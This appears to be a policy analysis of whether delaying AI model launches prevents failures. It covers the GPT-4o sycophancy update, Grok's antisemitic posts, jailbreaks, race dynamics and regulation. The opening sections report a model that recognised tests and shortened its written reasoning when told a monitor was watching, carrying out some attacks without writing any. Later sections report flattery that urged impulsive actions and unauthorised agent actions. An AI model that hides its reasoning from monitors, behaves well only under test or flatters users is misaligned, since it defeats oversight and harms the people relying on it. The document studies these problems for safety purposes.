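All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, an assumption that is becoming less safe. OpenAI reports that in 41.1% of samples from Apollo Research's tests, GPT-6 Astra wrote that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting.

Suppose a model detects half of 15,000 tests as tests and behaves well in those, whatever it would do outside testing. Only the other 7,500 count as evidence, and the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 1 in 2,500. If the model detects all of them, the testers have learned almost nothing about how it behaves outside testing, and another month of the same tests would not help.

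Astra may recognise tests more often than its written reasoning suggests. In one experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra wrote much less reasoning than it did without the warning, and it carried out some successful attacks without writing any. If it can leave out its reasoning about an attack, it might also leave out that it has recognised a test.

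Making tests more realistic is a good use of extra time. In the coding tasks that OpenAI replayed from real work, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test only 9.6% of the time, though this was more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.8%. OpenAI also asked another model to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. That model chose the simulated record 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

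When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still took about 57% fewer seriously unauthorised actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. So the tasks where Astra wrote that it recognised a test do not explain its better result, though it could still have behaved better because it recognised tests without mentioning them.

In June 2026, METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI was noticing and reporting it. METR warned that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Ten weeks later OpenAI launched Astra, which misbehaved much less in most of the company's tests. OpenAI had changed its training to reduce misbehaviour, which may fully explain the improvement. But METR had also written that ordinary testing before launch cannot show whether a model has merely become better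 at evading its monitors, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Delaying a launch helps with this only if the developer also gives evaluators that access.

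## Failures after delayed and undelayed launches

Whether more time before a launch would have prevented a failure depends on how the fault reached users. The developer may have known about it and accepted it, tested for it and missed it, never tested for it, or introduced it later with an update or a new product.

### Four kinds of failure

Delaying a launch helps least with faults that the developer knows about and accepts. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company expected some jailbreaks when it launched Claude Fable 5, because it doubted that anyone could make a model fully resistant to them. A delay prevents such failures only if the fault can be fixed and the developer is willing to wait for the fix.

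More testing time helps most with faults that a developer tests for but misses, as long as they are common enough to find. Microsoft presumably tested the filter meant to keep card numbers out of Recall's screenshots, but Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers* reports that in the preview it worked on only two shopping sites. The Register's *Tested* (2025) found that it still failed in many cases the next year. Journalists found these failures, so Microsoft probably could have too, but the problem may be harder to fix than to find, since it persisted through the months between the two tests.

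Running the same tests for longer won't reveal a fault that those tests don't cover. Bing's chatbot went wrong mainly in chats of 15 or more questions, and Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* says the company had not fully envisioned one popular use, social entertainment. Extra time would have helped only if Microsoft had used it to try the product in new ways or to follow up the complaints from India.

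Delaying one launch can't catch faults introduced by a later product. The ten-month delay before the first Sora launched did not stop people from using Sora 2 to make fake videos of dead celebrities, which only a delay of Sora 2 itself could have helped prevent.

Some failures fit more than one description. Gemini's pictures of people came from a new feature, but Google had also tuned that feature for diversity and overlooked historical requests. Outsiders often can't classify a failure with confidence, because they don't know what the developer knew.

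Most of these products had followed a long wait. Two failures from 2025 show what happened when companies released changes without one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users absurdly. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

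OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

The update went through four kinds of checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
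| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers about topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
| A/B test, in which a small share of users gets the new version | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users liked it |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to talk to | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's own rules for the model discouraged it. OpenAI had not finished developing a test for it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI reserves red teaming for frontier models and risky new products, so it probably did not red-team the update.

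The expert testers had more serious concerns than "slightly off" suggests. Drawing on their newspaper's interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and to keep them talking. Employees set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. But people in the A/B test preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily, and OpenAI launched it, a decision the company later described as "the wrong call".

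A longer A/B test of the same kind might have made the update look even better. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may be a symptom of their problems rather than the cause. Either way, a company that measures success by whether users come back each day can mistake a harmful change for an improvement.

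The possible benefit of a delay is clearer here than in most cases. A few more weeks might have let OpenAI finish its sycophancy test, which would very likely have caught a fault that users noticed at once. But staff had already raised the problem, so OpenAI could also have stopped the update without more testing.

OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began withdrawing the update the next day. By then the update had reached much of ChatGPT's audience, which was 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

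The withdrawal did not fully solve the problem, because OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was also sycophantic. It chose that version because an older one would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. ChatGPT's default model became noticeably less validating only with GPT-5, in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The withdrawn update was live for less than a week, so it is unlikely to explain most of these cases.

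OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a model's launch even when its metrics are good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, announce even subtle updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch. These changes address the cause fairly directly, since no rule had required anyone to act on the warning.

### Grok in July 2025

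xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the chatbot Grok, which answers users publicly on his social network X. On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic stereotypes about a user's surname. xAI stopped its public text replies that day. Musk had announced four days earlier that the company had improved Grok significantly.

Reporters first suspected an instruction that xAI had added over the weekend. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that the instruction told Grok "not [to] shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted it on Tuesday, July 8.

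xAI later gave a different explanation. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that a software update late on July 7 had accidentally restored old instructions for 16 hours. Grok was instructed to reply like a human, to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. It therefore joined in when a thread was hostile. xAI said it had identified the harmful lines in the instructions through experiments.

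Outsiders could not have spotted these lines in advance. xAI had published Grok's instructions in May, after the chatbot repeatedly raised false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. But Willison (2025) pointed out in *Grok 4* that the published version lacked the lines xAI later blamed. He also quoted the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a change of instructions doesn't push other companies' models into Nazism, so xAI's underlying approach to safety must have been looser. Bicking's argument is plausible, though xAI's experiments may still have correctly identified what triggered the posts.

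xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, on the night of July 9. The hour-long presentation did not mention the previous day's posts, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). The new model soon had related faults. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and repeated it. When they asked what it thought about a controversial subject, it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion first. xAI changed the instructions again.

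No test in June could have found the surname fault in that form, because the meme about Grok did not exist yet. Delaying the launch even a few days after July 8 would have given xAI a chance to ask the new model about the scandal. A delay of a few hours might have been enough to catch the fault behind the original posts if xAI had tried the changed software on hostile threads, since users provoked the failure within a day.

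xAI published no safety report with Grok 4. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the omission "reckless".

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on August 20, six weeks after the launch, reports that Grok 4 without its safeguards scored 60% to 71% on a virology troubleshooting test on which human experts score 22.1%. xAI had added filters against biological weapons but did not say when it added them. The public had therefore used the model for weeks before it could read about the ability that xAI considered the most worrying.

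The card also reports that Grok 4 answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests. This result is for the versions available in August, and xAI credits much of it to a refusal policy in the model's instructions. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, says that xAI apparently added such instructions in late August. If so, the July version lacked a safeguard that the published figures depend on. Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a page for customers of its cloud service, describes the model as "less aligned" than other models Microsoft had evaluated and sold through that service.

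Even the August card lists no test for hateful content. The closest is a political bias test, which compares how the model answers mirror-image questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse. A model that was equally hateful in both answers could get a perfect score.

By November, xAI was more explicit about when it tested its models. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes tests run before deployment that were largely similar to those for Grok 4.

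### Why delayed products can look worse

The GPT-4o update and Grok are well known because they failed, so they can't show how often quick launches fail. Many quick updates cause no trouble and get no press. Even a complete list of launches could mislead readers about the effect of delays, because developers tend to delay the launches they think are riskiest.

Suppose developers launch 150 products, of which 50 are risky and 100 are ordinary. Without a delay, 60% of the risky products and 10% of the ordinary ones have a serious failure. A delay halves both rates. Developers delay 40 of the risky products but only 20 of the ordinary ones:

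| Products | Failures after a delay | Failures without a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 12 of 40 (30%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Ordinary | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 13 of 60 (22%) | 14 of 90 (16%) |

Overall, the delayed products fail more often, but this does not show that delays do harm. Measuring the effect of a delay requires comparing risky products only with other risky ones. Outsiders can rarely do this, because the best evidence of how risky a product seemed before launch is in the developer's unpublished tests.

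Other distortions make delays look better than they are. A product that never launches, such as Llama 2 34B, can't fail in public. Companies that delay launches may also be more careful in general, in which case their products would fail less often even without the extra time.

Delaying launches at random would remove these distortions, but there are too few launches for a firm answer. Researchers would need about 40 launches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failures from 60% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level. Only about a dozen delays have enough public detail to examine.

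### Evidence that would do better

Before-and-after tests avoid the selection problem by comparing a product with itself. Recall comes closest to such a test, because Hagenah attacked both designs and could not break the encryption Microsoft had added to the second. This is good evidence that the extra time let Microsoft fix that fault, though flaws in the card-number filter show that Microsoft did not fix everything.

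The suspension of Fable 5 allows a similar comparison, though it came after the launch. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. During the suspension, which ended on July 1, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the method more than 99% of the time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the centre found both extremely strong, but it published no scores showing how much they had improved.

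The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests, as Mowshowitz had predicted any such fix would. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, so blocking this method may have prevented little harm. A better test would include methods the developer had not seen when building the fix.

In a staged rollout, a developer could randomly give some users the current version and others a version with another month of safety work, then compare failures over equal periods of use. This would suit common, reversible faults such as flattery. It would be a poor way to study help with biological weapons, because the harm is too rare to measure and too serious to risk.

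OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update gave some users the new version and others the old, but it measured whether people liked the model. A similar test that scored a sample of conversations for sycophancy could have exposed the fault before most users saw it. The volunteer trials OpenAI promised afterwards would produce useful complaints, but volunteers may behave differently from other users.

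The same problem affects most staged rollouts. For example, the cybersecurity organisations that got GPT-6 Astra first are less likely than the public to misuse a model, so a first week without incidents would be weak evidence that the wider release will be safe.

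## Who decides to delay, and under what pressure

Company executives usually decide whether to delay a launch, and they have to weigh testers' warnings against what their competitors are doing. Before OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, its expert testers noticed something wrong, but no rule required anyone to hold the update back.

### Who can stop a launch

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, then decides. The board oversees the process through a safety committee and can reverse the decision.

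The decision to delay a launch lies with someone who also answers for the company's revenue. The board can overrule that person only if it knows what is happening, but one OpenAI director reportedly learned only informally of Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India.

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether safeguards were good enough. They then had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors.

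### Exceptions for competition

OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards. The rationale is that withholding OpenAI's model would prevent less harm if people could get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI must first confirm that the competitor has released such a model and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

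Anthropic once promised to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its policy, in force since February 24, 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Both companies can relax their precautions because of what others do. OpenAI's clause is narrower, since it applies only after a competitor's release and sets a minimum. However, OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met, just as it decides whether a model is High or Critical.

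The LessWrong post *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* argues that companies should not decide whether their own models have crossed a threshold. It calls OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement too permissive and impossible to measure, and proposes that development stop when an independent body determines that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months. But two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, and METR's range for GPT-5.6 Sol, once it excluded cheating, was 13 to 11,400 hours. An independent body using the same tests could not have told whether the model had passed the two-month threshold.

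### Why close rivals cut precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models the effect of competition mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

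A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − *Δ*. Overtaking is worth about *s* − *Δ* to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up will therefore overtake if

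$$s-\Delta > (1-e)s, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad s > \Delta/e$$

A leader that wants to stay ahead can't choose a safety level above its lead divided by the enmity (*Δ*/*e*). With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the winning AI has at most a 20% chance of being safe. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead raises that maximum to 40%.

More teams increase the danger because the leader is usually less far ahead. The average gap between the top two is *μ*/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams, so it halves when the number of teams grows from two to five. The danger falls if skill differences matter more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger also tends to rise when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities.

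### The model and the postponements of 2026

The 2026 postponements at OpenAI and Anthropic seem to contradict this argument. Amodei says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google did not wait and released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

However, in the model, a leader can use some of its lead for safety. Anthropic's six-week training delay would use up about half of a three-month lead, so a company that far ahead would still be in front. Postponing a launch is an even weaker test of the model, in which the winner is whoever builds the AI first, not whoever releases it first. Anthropic's rule about pausing only with a significant lead is close to what the model predicts.

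The model also leaves out some reasons for caution. In it, a disaster hurts every team equally, but the break-in at Hugging Face brought scrutiny mainly to OpenAI. A company that expects customers or governments to punish it for an accident has reason to be careful even when rivals are close.

Amodei believes competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that when new employees join because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI's promise to admit embedded evaluators after Anthropic had done so fits this account, though the July incident gave OpenAI its own reasons.

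Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so it can lead on safety, and that this encourages others to race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field and that a company can still set an example from second place, but he thinks the leader has more influence.

### The suspicion of publicity

Some critics think companies advertise danger and delay to promote themselves. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of this since at least May 2025, when he said Amodei sensationalised legitimate concerns to get headlines. That October he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Regulatory capture means shaping rules to suit the companies they are meant to restrain.

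Anthropic published its essay on the training delay 11 days after its shares began trading, and the blog Tech Trenches is suspicious of the timing. The blog had dismissed Anthropic's earlier pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, arguing that Anthropic would never have to keep it. The new delay doesn't depend on what rivals do, but Anthropic alone decides when it has made enough progress to end the delay.

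Others suspect that safety is an excuse for a product that isn't ready, as some Hacker News commenters did when OpenAI postponed gpt-oss. R&D World partly shared this suspicion about the limited release of Mythos, pointing to Anthropic's shortage of computing power beforehand.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture, and maintained that the company tries to put caution before speed. Evidence outside the developers' control answers these accusations better. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, first disclosed the July break-in, and METR investigated it independently. Sacks had said in 2025 that there was no evidence for the level of alarm about superintelligence and job losses. The break-in is evidence that AI agents can get out of control, but it is not evidence about job losses.

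A delay can be real even if it brings good publicity. Microsoft had little publicity to gain from postponing Recall, and Hagenah could check the result. Anthropic's postponed launches are the hardest to check because the company did not name the models. Its training delay falls in between because the company's filing to investors supports it.

### What the law can require

As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws in the European Union or the United States requires developers to get a frontier model approved before launch. The EU comes closest. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model and ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide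 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* classes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws. California's law has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, as well as a report on each new frontier model by the time they launch it. A launch may have to wait until the report is ready, but no official decides whether the results are good enough.

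New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule could have forced a company to delay a launch, which a rule that only requires disclosure can't do.

Disclosure is also a limited check on company policy, because a company can satisfy the law with one document and make its decisions by another. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

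The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has even less legal force. Donald Trump signed it on September 29 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. It relies on self-regulation, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

Even so, the US government has stopped a frontier model, Claude Fable 5. It issued the order in June, after the launch, and did not base it on any of the state laws or the accord.

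### Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing

In June, Amodei proposed rules modelled on those for aircraft. A government agency or licensed private testers would examine models trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a launch, which regulators currently lack the power to do.

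Anthropic's CEO previously favoured transparency laws, partly because rules written too early might have missed the real risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

In November Amodei extended the proposal to training and internal use. Regulators could block training, internal use or a launch if a model posed an unacceptable risk or reached certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a qualified agency would set the thresholds and that Amodei gave no figures. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. States could set stricter rules, and compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits.

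Sacks attacked the general idea in August as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He predicted that models would wait in line for tests while China overtook the United States. Trump has also argued for lighter rules by citing the risk of China catching up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

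How long testing would take depends on how regulators organise it. Sacks compared it with the approval of aircraft and drugs, which takes years. METR's work on GPT-5, which began four weeks before release, may be a closer comparison. But a regulator that could block a launch would need stronger evidence than METR did, and companies might challenge its decisions.

Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. He estimates that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the wait equals between a sixth and a half of that lead, and companies would face it again with each major advance. They would lose less of the lead than that, since other research could continue during the wait. Amodei would also try to preserve the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting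 off its remote access to data centres.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also argues that rules that only companies with many lawyers can manage would keep newcomers out. Exempting small companies partly answers the second objection, but a newcomer would face the rules as soon as it became a serious competitor.

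In June, Amodei proposed limiting the blocking power to the four dangers and adding protections against political favouritism. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that officials would have to follow a clear procedure. The suspension of Fable 5 shows that officials can already intervene without such a law, so a well-written law might restrain both officials and companies.

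Mowshowitz worries that the rules would be too weak. He writes that the major developers already test their models, so a legal duty to test would change little unless a bad result had consequences. He thinks Anthropic should explain how to ensure such consequences.

### Pachocki's common limits

On November 22, eight days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. One possible condition for crossing them is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Sam Altman supported the idea. In September, OpenAI had written that meeting safety standards should take priority over increasing capabilities faster.

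Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives a probability *p* to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, and lower is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.91 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens. A score of 0.7 corresponds to about 2 tokens.

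Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the scores at which OpenAI saw new abilities:

| Log-perplexity | Ability |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | More expected, but OpenAI does not know which |

The last row contains the main argument for a limit of this kind. A developer can't write a test for an ability it hasn't thought of, but it can measure perplexity during pretraining and stop before the model goes beyond the range already tried. Tests before launch come too late to prevent the model from passing that point.

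But perplexity misses much of what makes a model dangerous. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that it covers only pretraining and that scores from different companies are hard to compare, because they divide text into tokens differently and use different data. He also points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed all the progress OpenAI made between the two models through post-training. Pachocki wants to use other measurements too, which would help if they covered post-training.

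Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the plan leaves open who would check whether a developer had met the conditions for crossing it. He also acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores shows competitors where it stands. In the race model, that knowledge tends to increase the danger, so publishing them may do more harm than good unless the other developers also accept a limit.

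Such an agreement may need government help. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging", probably because competition law restricts agreements among rivals to hold back their products.
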